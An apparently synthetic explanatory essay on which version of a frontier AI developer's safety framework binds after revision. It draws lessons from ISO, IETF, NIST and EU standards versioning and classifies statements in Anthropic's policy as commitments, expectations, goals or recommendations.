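# Which version binds when frontier AI safety commitments are revised or superseded

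## What safety frameworks promise and what it means for a version to bind

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Anthropic (2023) wrote the first one to address harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Much of a framework is explanation, but the parts that matter most for accountability are its commitments, which are statements that the developer will or will not do something specified. Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic, for example, brought nine versions into force between September 2023 and July 2026, so anyone who wants to hold a developer to a commitment has to decide which version to read.

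Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, with advice from ARC Evals, a testing group later renamed METR. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to write such frameworks. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by December 2025.

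Most of these frameworks began as voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described the company's policy as a set of protocols it was "unilaterally adopting". Legislators took up the idea later. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces parts of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act to the companies' own documents.

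### Thresholds, safeguards and system cards

The core commitment in most frameworks is that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called the capability threshold, the developer must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. Safeguards are the security, deployment and monitoring measures that a framework requires or describes. They include protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), filters that block dangerous requests, and logs of what the model does.

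Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which METR quotes, a model that reaches a "High" threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

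OpenAI applied that rule in August 2026. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, a model still in development. It tightened security, began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the stricter controls. On 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that the model had met the threshold. Between those dates Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models; according to OpenAI, Astra had no part in the breach.)

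Anthropic's 2023 policy applied the same principle to training as well as release. The company promised to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without better techniques. Because a model can cross a threshold between two tests, Anthropic aimed for tests that would trigger at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. It also planned for changes to the policy during a training run. If a test triggered and analysis showed that the test had been too cautious, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before training continued.

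All twelve frameworks that METR reviewed have terms for updating the document. Fewer have capability thresholds (nine) or conditions for halting development (eight).

Outsiders mostly see a framework at work through system cards, which developers publish with new models to describe what each model can do, how the developer tested it and what safeguards apply. Anthropic promised such documents in 2023 under the older name "model cards". OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to publish its findings under the framework with each frontier release.

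A system card covers only one model, though, and a developer can report a decision about a threshold elsewhere. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, Anthropic judged that the model had not met its threshold for automated AI research. The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Both statements can be true, because the threshold covered progress that Anthropic would "observe or expect". But a reader who checked only the card would not have known that Anthropic considered the threshold met.

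### What "bind" can mean

A developer that adopts a safety framework voluntarily is not necessarily free to ignore it afterward. Anthropic called its *Responsible Scaling Policy* "a public commitment" in version 2.2 (2025) and "our voluntary framework" in version 3.4 (2026). A framework can be both, and it can bind in several senses, each of which relies on different people for enforcement.

A framework binds inside a company when staff have to follow it and somebody can hold them to account. Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic lets employees report suspected breaches anonymously, gives its board quarterly updates on those reports, and plans to commission an outside review of its procedures about once a year. These measures constrain engineers, but they constrain senior leaders less, because the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, also decides how to interpret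 it and joins the chief executive in proposing changes to the board.

Reputation influences the leadership more directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes that recruits choose a company for a practice it is known for and tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take an interest in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. His evidence is his own experience of hiring, and he has a stake in the conclusion, but the account is plausible. It also complicates the question of which version binds, because people remember the promise that impressed them. An employee who joined because of the 2023 promise to pause may hold the company to it in 2026, regardless of the current text.

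Contracts and the general law that applies to any business can also make a safety commitment binding. Anthropic's 2023 policy required its contracts with distribution partners to include some means of binding them to the same or similar safety measures. The duty then comes from the contract, and its wording determines which version applies. If the contract cites the policy of a particular date, that text still binds the parties after the policy is revised, but if it cites the policy "as amended", each revision binds them in turn. Under general law, a company that misleads its customers or investors about its safety practices may be liable for the false statement, even if it never had a duty to follow those practices.

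Statute is the newest way for a framework to become binding. The clearest example is SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework a regulator enforces may not be the developer's best-known one, so readers have to check which document the law applies to. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise leaves legal duties that go beyond its policy to "separate compliance frameworks".

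These kinds of force can end at different times. When a developer withdraws a promise, it may stop governing the developer's staff at once but remain binding under a contract for years and continue to shape what the public expects.

### A promise in January and a release in June

An invented case shows why the date matters. On 10 January a developer publishes version 1.0 of its safety framework. In it, the developer promises that outside experts will test any model likely to cross its biological-weapons threshold, once within thirty days of the start of training and again before release. The developer starts training such a model on 3 March, so the first test is due by 2 April. On 12 May version 1.1 takes effect, which promises only one test, before release, and allows the developer's own staff to carry it out. The staff test the model in early June, and the developer releases it on 20 June.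 No outside expert has tested it. In September a journalist asks whether the developer kept its word.

| Version the journalist applies | Outside test due by 2 April | Test before release on 20 June |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 throughout, the version in force when the developer made the promise | Promise broken | Promise broken |
| The version in force when each act took place | Promise broken (1.0) | Promise kept (1.1) |
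| 1.1 throughout, the version in force when the journalist judges | No test due | Promise kept |

The case for the January text is that people may have relied on it. Between January and May, an engineer may have taken a job, or a legislator may have dropped a bill, because the developer promised outside testing. If the developer can narrow the promise after others have acted on it, the promise was worth less than it seemed. Taken literally, however, this rule would bind a developer to its earliest text for ever, even if that text contained mistakes. The rule needs a cut-off, and the start of training is a natural one, because by then the developer has committed money to a particular model and has a fair idea of what it may be able to do.

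Judging each act by the version then in force is closer to how people ordinarily apply rules. The version in force is the one that has taken effect and has not yet been replaced. Anthropic judged itself this way in October 2024. On the day version 2.0 of its policy took effect, it published a list of instances in which it had fallen short of version 1.0, and the list remains on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). One entry concerns a round of tests that finished three days after the three-month deadline in version 1.0. The tests would have been on time under version 2.0, which extended the interval to six months.

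Outside reviewers also need to be careful with dates. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed an early-warning threshold "at the time". Anthropic had reworded its threshold for automated research in version 3.4, only a week before 15 July.

An obvious weakness of the rule is that a developer expecting a breach can change the text first. In the invented case, the revision comes 39 days before the release, but the verdict would be the same if it came one day before. The rule also does not clearly settle which version governs an act that lasts months, such as a training run that begins under one version and ends under another. A one-sentence transitional rule specifying which version governs work already under way, such as "Models in training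 on 12 May remain under version 1.0", would deal with both problems.

The case for judging everything by the text in force in September is weaker and rests on convenience. A casual reader may do this without noticing, by reading the current version on the developer's website. The error can also be unfair to the developer. If the developer had brought back outside testing in August, the journalist would now be condemning the June release under a requirement that did not exist in June. The newest text does determine what the developer must do next, since a superseded version no longer governs new conduct.

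The version in force at the time of the act is therefore the sensible default for deciding whether a developer broke its own rules. Critics can still object separately that the developer should not have changed the rule partway through building a model.

### Four ways a promise can change

In the example so far, the invented developer has announced its change. It could have weakened the same promise in other ways, and each would leave the journalist with different evidence.

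In an announced revision, the developer issues a new version with an effective date and says what changed. It may add a changelog (its own list of the changes) or a redline (a copy that marks every insertion and deletion). Anthropic offers redlines for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, a complete rewrite whose reasoning it explained in a separate post (Anthropic, 2026). An announced revision can weaken a promise a great deal, but the journalist at least knows when it happened.

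Suppose instead that the developer replaces "outside experts" with "qualified experts" in version 1.0 without changing the version number or date. This is an unannounced edit, a change that the publisher neither announces nor records. The journalist, like everyone else outside the company, can no longer tell from the file which wording was in force on 20 June, and has to rely on saved copies or other people's quotations. The March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), for instance, preserves OpenAI's original rule that it could deploy only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards. OpenAI openly replaced that framework a month later, but such a quotation would be just as useful if the company had done so quietly.

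A developer can also move a promise to another document, which may change its force even if the words survive. Anthropic keeps many of its safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and in version 3.4 Anthropic describes them as "not hard commitments" but public goals. One of these goals appears in both the policy and the Roadmap, in different words. In the policy, Anthropic plans for its internal testers to perform "better" than outside bug hunters at getting past its safeguards. In the Roadmap, the goal was to match or exceed them, and only for safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the narrower goal as completed on 6 October 2026. Anthropic explains in a footnote to the policy that the policy's list of company plans is an overview and adds nothing to the documents it summarises, which suggests that the Roadmap wording governs.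 Without that footnote, a reader could fairly argue that the broader promise was still open.

The hardest change to detect is a new interpretation of unchanged text. The invented developer could keep the words "outside experts" but decide that contractors on its own payroll qualify, and a redline would show no change. Real frameworks leave room for this because their terms are often new and imprecise. After Anthropic published version 3.0, readers pointed out that its threshold for automated research could mean either a doubling in the pace of AI progress or a doubling in researchers' productivity. Anthropic settled the question publicly by issuing version 3.1 and stating that it meant the pace of progress. If it had settled the question in an internal memo, outsiders would not have known which threshold it was using.

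## How standards bodies mark binding text and replace old editions

Standards bodies have dealt with these problems for much longer than AI developers have. Manufacturers, test laboratories and regulators work from documents that change every few years, and a company that builds to the wrong edition may be unable to sell its product. Standards bodies have therefore developed conventions for showing which sentences bind and which edition applies. The most useful for comparison come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. European Union law also attaches legal consequences to particular editions.

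### Which sentences bind

ISO shares its drafting rules, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2*, with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology. When the two bodies issued the ninth edition in May 2021, the IEC also offered a redline showing the changes from the previous edition (ISO/IEC, 2021).

Under the Directives, drafters divide a standard into normative and informative elements. Normative elements set out what the standard covers and what people must do to conform to it. Informative elements, such as the foreword, introduction, notes and examples, help readers understand the standard and may not contain requirements. An annex can be either, so each has the word "normative" or "informative" under its title. Standard Norge's *Opplæringstrinn II* (2024), a course for people who write Norwegian standards, covers the same distinction and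 explains that a national annex can add requirements only where the main standard allows them, and may not contradict it.

A normative clause can contain advice as well as requirements, so whether a sentence is binding depends on its verb as well as its position. "Shall" marks a requirement, which a party must meet to claim conformity. "Should" marks a recommendation, which ISO/IEC (2004) described in an earlier edition as "preferred but not necessarily required". "May" gives permission, while "can" states only that something is possible or that someone is able to do it.

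Changing one word in the invented developer's January promise changes what the developer has committed to, though a casual reader could easily miss the difference. If outside experts "shall" test the model before release, the developer has to bring them in. If they "should" test it, the developer can use its own staff and still conform. If they "may" test it, the developer has only agreed to let them. If they "can" test it, the sentence only describes what outside experts are able to do.

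ISO's drafters reserve "must" for constraints that come from outside the standard, such as a statute or a law of physics, and do not use it for the standard's own requirements. ISO's drafting guide explains that a standard may not require compliance with the law, because everyone has to obey the law while using an ISO standard is voluntary. Even a "shall" therefore binds only people who claim to follow the standard, or whom a contract or statute obliges to follow it. An ISO standard resembles a voluntary safety framework in that respect.

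The IETF uses similar words with different meanings. It publishes its specifications in a numbered series called Requests for Comments, or RFCs, and in March 1997 Scott Bradner defined key words for them in RFC 2119. An author adopts these definitions by adding a sentence near the start of the specification.

| Force of the sentence | ISO and IEC | IETF |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | shall | MUST, SHALL, REQUIRED |
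| Recommendation | should | SHOULD, RECOMMENDED |
| Permission | may | MAY, OPTIONAL |
| Possibility or ability | can | no key word |
| Constraint from outside the document | must | no key word |

An IETF recommendation is stronger than an ISO one, and closer to a requirement with room for exceptions. An ISO "should" leaves the reader free to choose another course without explanation. Under RFC 2119, anyone who departs from a SHOULD needs a valid reason and must first understand and weigh the consequences.

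RFC 2119 also left it unclear whether a lowercase "must" was a requirement or ordinary English, because Bradner wrote that the key words were "often" capitalised. RFC 2119 itself uses a lowercase "must" and an uppercase "MUST" in consecutive sentences, as the editing firm EditFast notes on its page *API and Technical Documentation Editing and Proofreading Services*. Twenty years later, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), published as RFC 8174, resolved the ambiguity for new specifications by giving the defined meanings only to the capitalised words.

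Leiba also cautioned that authors do not have to use the key words, and that a sentence without them can still be normative. Readers who search only for capitals will therefore miss some requirements. For specifications from before 2017, readers still have to judge a lowercase "must" by its context. Leiba's caution may also be useful to readers of safety frameworks.

### Dated and undated references

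Standards often cite other standards, and the form of the citation determines which edition applies when the cited standard is revised. A dated reference, such as "ISO/IEC 27001:2013", names one edition by its year. An undated reference gives only the number, "ISO/IEC 27001". ISO's usual wording for the reference list is "For dated references, only the edition cited applies." For undated references, the latest edition applies, including any amendments.

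The 2013 edition of ISO/IEC 27001, the main international standard for managing information security, had an annex of 114 security controls. In October 2022, ISO and the IEC published a new edition that merged many of these and added some new ones, for a total of 93. Suppose a supplier had signed a contract in 2020 that required it to conform to "ISO/IEC 27001". Under ISO's convention for undated references, the supplier's duties changed in October 2022, although neither party had changed the contract. If the contract had cited "ISO/IEC 27001:2013", the duties would have stayed the same.

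An undated reference saves work, because nobody has to update the citing document each time the cited one changes, but it also means the drafters accept changes they have not seen. The ISO/IEC rules therefore let drafters leave out the date only when they cite a whole document and can accept all future changes to it. If they cite a particular clause or table, they have to give the date, since the next edition may number it differently.

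The IETF offers a similar choice. An RFC number always identifies a single text, so a citation of RFC 2119 works like a dated reference. But the IETF also gives some RFCs a shared label. The index kept by the RFC Editor, the office that publishes the series, lists RFC 2119 (Bradner, 1997) and RFC 8174 (Leiba, 2017) together as Best Current Practice 14. A citation of that label in 2010 referred only to RFC 2119, but since May 2017 the same citation has referred to both documents.

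### How ISO, the IETF and NIST replace a text

At ISO, replacement begins with a periodic review. At least once every five years, ISO asks its national members whether to keep a standard as it is, change it or withdraw it. If they confirm the standard, the text and its date stay the same, and ISO's catalogue records the year of the confirmation. A standard dated 2012 can therefore still be in force in 2024, and readers have to check the catalogue to find out whether it is.

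If the members want a limited change, the responsible committee can write an amendment, which ISO publishes as a separate document with its own identifier. In February 2024, for example, ISO amended its quality management standard, ISO 9001:2015, to require organisations to consider whether climate change is relevant to them. The amendment's identifier is ISO 9001:2015/Amd 1:2024, so anyone citing the standard can say whether they include it.

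A corrigendum only corrects drafting or printing mistakes that could lead people to apply the standard wrongly, and a committee may not use it to update old content. For larger changes, the committee writes a new edition with the same number and a new year. ISO then marks the old edition as withdrawn and links it to its successor in the catalogue. Members can also withdraw a standard without replacing it.

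The IETF is stricter and never changes the content of an RFC after publication, though the RFC Editor may reissue the file in a new format. To change a rule, the IETF publishes a new RFC with its own number and labels it "Updates" or "Obsoletes" at the top. "Updates" means that the new document modifies or adds to the old one, so the reader needs both. "Obsoletes" means that the new document replaces the old one and can stand alone. The RFC index also marks the older document, so the entry for RFC 2119 now has the note "Updated by RFC 8174".

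Neither label specifies when engineers should stop using an old protocol. In August 2018 the IETF published RFC 8446, which defines version 1.3 of TLS, the protocol that protects most web traffic. RFC 8446 obsoletes the RFC that defined version 1.2, but websites legitimately went on supporting version 1.2 for years. The IETF had replaced the document, and server operators decided when to change their software.

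Because the text of an RFC is fixed, the IETF records corrections separately, in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*. Anyone can report an error, and a reviewer then verifies the report, rejects it or holds it for a future revision. In May 2017 a reader noticed that RFC 8174 has "usage of the key words have" where the grammar calls for "has". Three days later a reviewer marked the report "Held for Document Update", and the mistake is still in the RFC. In March 2022 another reader asked for more recent web addresses in the same document, and the RFC Editor rejected the request the following month. RFC 2119 has contained the misspelling "retransmisssions" since 1997.

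Leaving a spelling mistake in place for almost thirty years assures readers that nobody has altered an RFC since they last read it. A publisher that corrects spelling without notice could also change "shall" to "should" without notice. ISO and the IETF avoid this problem by using separate processes for correcting mistakes and making substantive changes. ISO's committees cannot weaken a requirement through a corrigendum, and the IETF's reviewers are not supposed to accept an erratum that would alter what the community agreed.

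NIST keeps its withdrawn publications available and adds a notice at the front with the date of withdrawal and the name of any successor. Withdrawal and supersession are different events, so a withdrawn publication may have no successor. In May 2005 NIST withdrew Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, the Data Encryption Standard, because the method no longer gave enough protection. There was no FIPS 46-4, and agencies had to move to methods in other standards.

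NIST also publishes new interpretations of standards whose text has not changed. Laboratories that test encryption products against a standard regularly meet cases that its drafters did not foresee. NIST addresses these cases in a public document called Implementation Guidance, which has numbered entries that it adds and revises over time. These entries can change what a vendor has to do in practice, so it also matters which version of the guidance applies. But a vendor can see that the interpretation has changed and cite the entry that changed it.

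### The edition that EU law recognises

In the EU, a standard can acquire legal effect without becoming compulsory. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body develops at the European Commission's request to support a particular law. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, an AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard "shall be presumed" to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. A company may show compliance another way, but if it follows the standard, an authority that doubts its compliance has to explain what is wrong, so companies have a strong reason to use it.

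The presumption depends on publication of the standard's reference in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission said that it asks a standards body for a standard and reviews the result. If the assessment is positive, the Commission adopts a decision that publishes the reference. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that officials compare the standard with the requirements of the Act before they publish its reference.

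The standards body therefore decides which edition of a standard is the latest, but a company gets the presumption only from the edition the Commission chooses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), the standards bodies adopted EN 18286:2026, the first EU standard for the AI Act, on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October. During those 94 days, a company could follow the finished text but gain no presumption from it.

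The gap can be more awkward when the Official Journal already cites an earlier edition of a standard. The standards body may publish a second edition and withdraw the first from its catalogue while the Official Journal still cites the first. The company then has to choose between the edition that the experts prefer and the one that the law recognises, until the European Commission amends its list of references by a further decision. On 8 April 2025, for example, the Commission amended its 2021 decision on standards for diagnostic medical devices.

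When the Commission cites a new edition, it can leave the old reference in place until a stated date, and companies can rely on either edition until then. For example, it could cite a second edition of EN 18286 on 1 March 2029 and withdraw the reference to the first on 1 September 2030. A company that certifies its procedures in June 2029 could use either edition, but from September 2030 only the new one would give the presumption of conformity. The decision would state both dates, so a court would not have to work out a fair transition period.

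The AI Act may need this arrangement soon. CEN and CENELEC, the two standards bodies responsible, decided in 2025 to speed up their work on AI. Normally their national members comment on a draft in a stage called the enquiry and then hold a formal vote. Temporary rules let the bodies skip the vote if the enquiry goes well (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The committee then deals with the members' comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after the first is published.

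As of late 2026, EN 18286 is the only harmonised standard for the Act. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. The European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026) describes the rest as still in development. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 for delivery by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In May 2026 they sent national members two further drafts for comment: CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the first part, on logging, of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

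The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lists the late standards among the reasons for the change. The rules for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 where the AI is part of a product that other EU laws already regulate. Companies can therefore use EN 18286 to prepare before these rules apply.

Most models from the companies that publish safety frameworks fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those rules. It points developers to a code of practice instead, which cannot give them the presumption of conformity that harmonised standards can.

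In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation on standards. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards among the problems behind the proposal. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for writing a standard from six years to four, and to let companies use interim results to support a claim that they conform. Allowing interim results would help companies waiting for a finished standard, but a text could then matter legally before it became an edition, and someone would need to record which interim text a company had used.

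### From FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3

The transition between two American encryption standards shows what a full set of dates looks like. FIPS 140 sets the security requirements for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data. A vendor sends its module to an approved laboratory, and if the module passes, NIST and its Canadian partner agency issue a certificate. The certificate matters to US agencies because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data that relies on an unvalidated module as unencrypted.

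The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 on 22 March 2019. It took effect on 22 September 2019 and, in NIST's words, "supersedes FIPS 140-2". Yet NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* has a section headed "FIPS 140-2 Continues". FIPS 140-3 had replaced FIPS 140-2 as the standard, but laboratories could not test against it yet and vendors had products halfway through testing, so NIST set separate dates for separate activities.

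| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2019 | FIPS 140-3 took effect, while NIST went on certifying modules under FIPS 140-2 |
| 22 September 2020 | NIST began to accept modules for certification under FIPS 140-3 |
| 22 September 2021 | NIST stopped accepting modules for new FIPS 140-2 certificates, except from vendors with an extension |
| 1 April 2022 | The extensions ended |
| 22 September 2026 | All remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates were due to move to the historical list |

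For a year, vendors could choose between the two editions. In September 2020, NIST still planned to stop accepting new modules under the old edition a year later, though it already had a long queue of modules to review. By June 2021, it had added an exception for vendors that had signed a contract with a laboratory before 15 June 2021, if the laboratory had requested an extension and NIST had accepted the request. The exception protected companies that had already committed money to the old edition, much as a cut-off at the start of training would protect an AI developer.

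Certificates that vendors already held instead stayed active for five years or until 21 September 2026, whichever came first. The certificate for a module that passed on 1 March 2022 would normally have stayed active until the end of February 2027, so its vendor lost about five months. Vendors could still make small changes to a certified module after April 2022, but only if, according to an archived NIST page, the changes left the certificate's end date as it was. Without that condition, a vendor could have kept an old certificate active indefinitely through minor updates.

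Moving a certificate to the historical list does not cancel it. Agencies could put modules with active FIPS 140-2 certificates into new systems until 21 September 2026. After that date, NIST still supports buying and using these modules for existing systems. On 1 October 2026, therefore, an agency running a system from 2023 could keep its FIPS 140-2 module, but an agency building a new system could not use the same module and needed one certified under FIPS 140-3.

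The transition seems to have gone ahead as planned. *The FIPS 140-3 Deadline*, an article by the security company Keyfactor, reports that every remaining certificate moved on 21 September 2026. That is a day earlier than NIST's most recent schedule but matches the 2020 schedule. By 28 November, NIST's *IUT List*, which names the modules in testing, included a FIPS 140-3 entry for a cockpit voice recorder.

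NIST used the same method on a smaller scale for individual encryption techniques. A NIST table lists one date for new submissions under an outdated technique and another for moving existing certificates to the historical list. For an old digital signature method, the dates were 31 August and 1 September 2020, so vendors had no grace period. For a key exchange method, submissions closed on 31 December 2020, and the entry for existing certificates is "N/A". Whether a transitional rule is generous or harsh, people can know in advance how it will affect them.

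FIPS 140-3 also depends on a dated reference. For most of the new requirements, NIST refers vendors to ISO/IEC 19790:2012. Later ISO editions do not change what American vendors have to do unless NIST adopts them, so NIST may be enforcing requirements that ISO's experts have since improved.

### What settles which edition applies

If the developer in the invented case had followed these conventions, the journalist could have quickly answered the question about the June release. A fixed identifier, such as a version number never reused for a different text, would have let the journalist identify the exact commitment, and a preserved copy of the old text would have let the journalist read it. An explicit replacement notice would have shown that version 1.1 replaced the old version on 12 May. Only a transitional rule would have settled which version applied to a model already in training on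 that day.

Standards bodies do not reliably say when an old edition stops applying. ISO does not tell companies when to stop using a withdrawn edition, and the IETF rarely gives a date for abandoning an obsolete protocol. The dates mostly come from the organisations that rely on the standard. The European Commission sets them for EU law, NIST's certification programme set them for FIPS 140, and an international association of accreditation bodies gave companies until 31 October 2025 to move their certificates to the new edition of ISO/IEC 27001. A developer with a voluntary framework both writes the text and applies it to itself, so if it leaves out the transitional rule, no one else is likely to supply one.

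The conventions also do little to stop a standard from becoming weaker. An ISO committee can replace a "shall" with a "should" in the next edition, and the catalogue will list that edition like any other. Procedure restrains the committee, because national members with different interests have to agree, often after years of negotiation. A company cannot easily reproduce that negotiation, even though it can adopt the labels quickly. The procedure also has critics. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more openness about how the standards bodies develop their AI standards.

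Limited access is another weakness. The seller of EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), offers the text only after purchase, and the free sample comes from the January 2026 draft. Anyone checking a company's claim to conform must therefore pay or read a version that the final one has replaced. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about toy safety, that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them. CEN and CENELEC (2025) accept that free reading access is an important issue but want to protect their copyright, and sales help fund their work. Safety frameworks are more accessible because developers publish them free of charge.

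An undated reference to a standard can change a developer's commitment without any edit to its text, and even a careful publisher can overlook this. Suppose a developer numbers every version of its framework, keeps the old ones online and publishes a redline with each change. If the framework promises to protect model weights "in accordance with ISO/IEC 27001", that promise changes when ISO and the IEC publish a new edition, but the redlines don't show it. To find out what the promise meant on a given day, a reader has to look up which edition of the standard was the latest at the time, and may have to buy it.

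## How company frameworks mark their promises and provide for amendment

AI developers have no common drafting rules like ISO's for "shall" and "should", so readers have to work out how binding each sentence in a safety framework is. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it promises to do from what it recommends to the whole industry in its policy. The latest version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026.

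### Ten statements from Anthropic's policy

A developer that acts against a commitment has broken it. An expectation is a forecast, so a developer whose expectation turns out wrong has misjudged something but not broken its word. A goal is a result the developer will work towards, and a recommendation is advice to the industry that the developer does not promise to follow alone. Ten statements from Anthropic's version 3.4 are classified below. Several concern Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger from its current models.

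| What Anthropic states in version 3.4 | Class | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| It "will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Commitment | A gap of more than six months |
| It "will not impose" contract terms that could stop staff from raising safety concerns in public | Commitment | One such contract |
| It will keep to the safeguards described in a Risk Report, or report noteworthy changes | Commitment with two ways to comply | An important change that it does not report |
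| It "will delay" its most capable models until it matches its competitors' safety, if all of them have strong measures | Conditional commitment | Going ahead although the condition holds |
| It "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | Expectation | Hard to show from outside |
| It "expect[s] to continuously meet" the industry criteria for known chemical and biological weapons | Expectation | A wrong forecast, but no breach |
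| It "broadly expect[s] to lead the industry" in practices that reduce risk | Expectation | A wrong forecast, but no breach |
| It will reach an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all critical AI development | Goal | Missing the target date, but no breach |
| It "will work toward" regular public review of its Risk Reports by outsiders | Goal | Making no effort |
| "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" that its AI systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage | Recommendation | None for Anthropic alone |

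The word "commit" is a more reliable guide to these classes than "will", which is a poor one because Anthropic uses it in six of the ten statements, including both goals. Anthropic commits to its governance measures, such as the rule about staff contracts, and an appendix lists its commitments that depend on competitors. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

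The promise about safeguards in Risk Reports is unusual because describing a safeguard there commits Anthropic to disclosing its removal, though not to keeping it in place. If Anthropic describes a filter for dangerous requests in its August report and removes the filter in September, it keeps the promise by reporting the removal, normally in the next Risk Report.

The commitments that depend on competitors could restrict Anthropic more, but outsiders would struggle to show that they apply. Anthropic must delay development and deployment as needed if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one. This duty lasts until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If a competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar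 cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether such conditions have been met.

A developer can also do more than its policy requires. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Because the company had promised only to consider a pause, it could resume releases without amending its policy, unless one of the competitor scenarios also applied.

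In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic has almost no meaningful commitments about model releases. He objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. He is largely right about releases. Most of the policy's firm promises concern publishing, staff and oversight, and it can oblige Anthropic to hold a model back only in the competitor scenarios. The procedural promises are still worth having, because an outsider can check whether a report came out on time far more easily than whether a safety argument was strong enough.

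### Text that only summarises other text

Anthropic sets out its thresholds in a table with one column for its own plans and another for its recommendations to the industry. The footnote in the red-teaming example makes the column of company plans only a summary, and this also affects several larger promises.

One promise concerns the protections that Anthropic calls ASL-3, which include filters, access controls and measures against theft of model weights. Anthropic writes in the column that it "will maintain or improve on" these protections. GovAI treats this as a main example of a commitment that Anthropic makes regardless of its competitors, but no other section of the policy repeats it. The fuller wording is in the Frontier Safety Roadmap, in a section on what the company expects as AI improves. There Anthropic "plan[s] to maintain or improve" the protections, and shortly afterward writes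 that it "can and will maintain the rigor" of them.

The promise is probably still a commitment, because the footnote describes the column as a summary of commitments and the Roadmap also uses the word "will". But it depends on a document that Anthropic describes as subject to change. If Anthropic deleted the passage from the Roadmap, the column would summarise a text that no longer existed, and readers could reasonably disagree about whether the promise still applied.

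Elsewhere the column is broader than the detailed rules. According to the column, Anthropic will publish Risk Reports "subject to external review" for models that reach the threshold for automated research. The detailed rules, which take precedence under the footnote, require outside review of a report on such models only if Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that readers could not judge the conclusions, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review.

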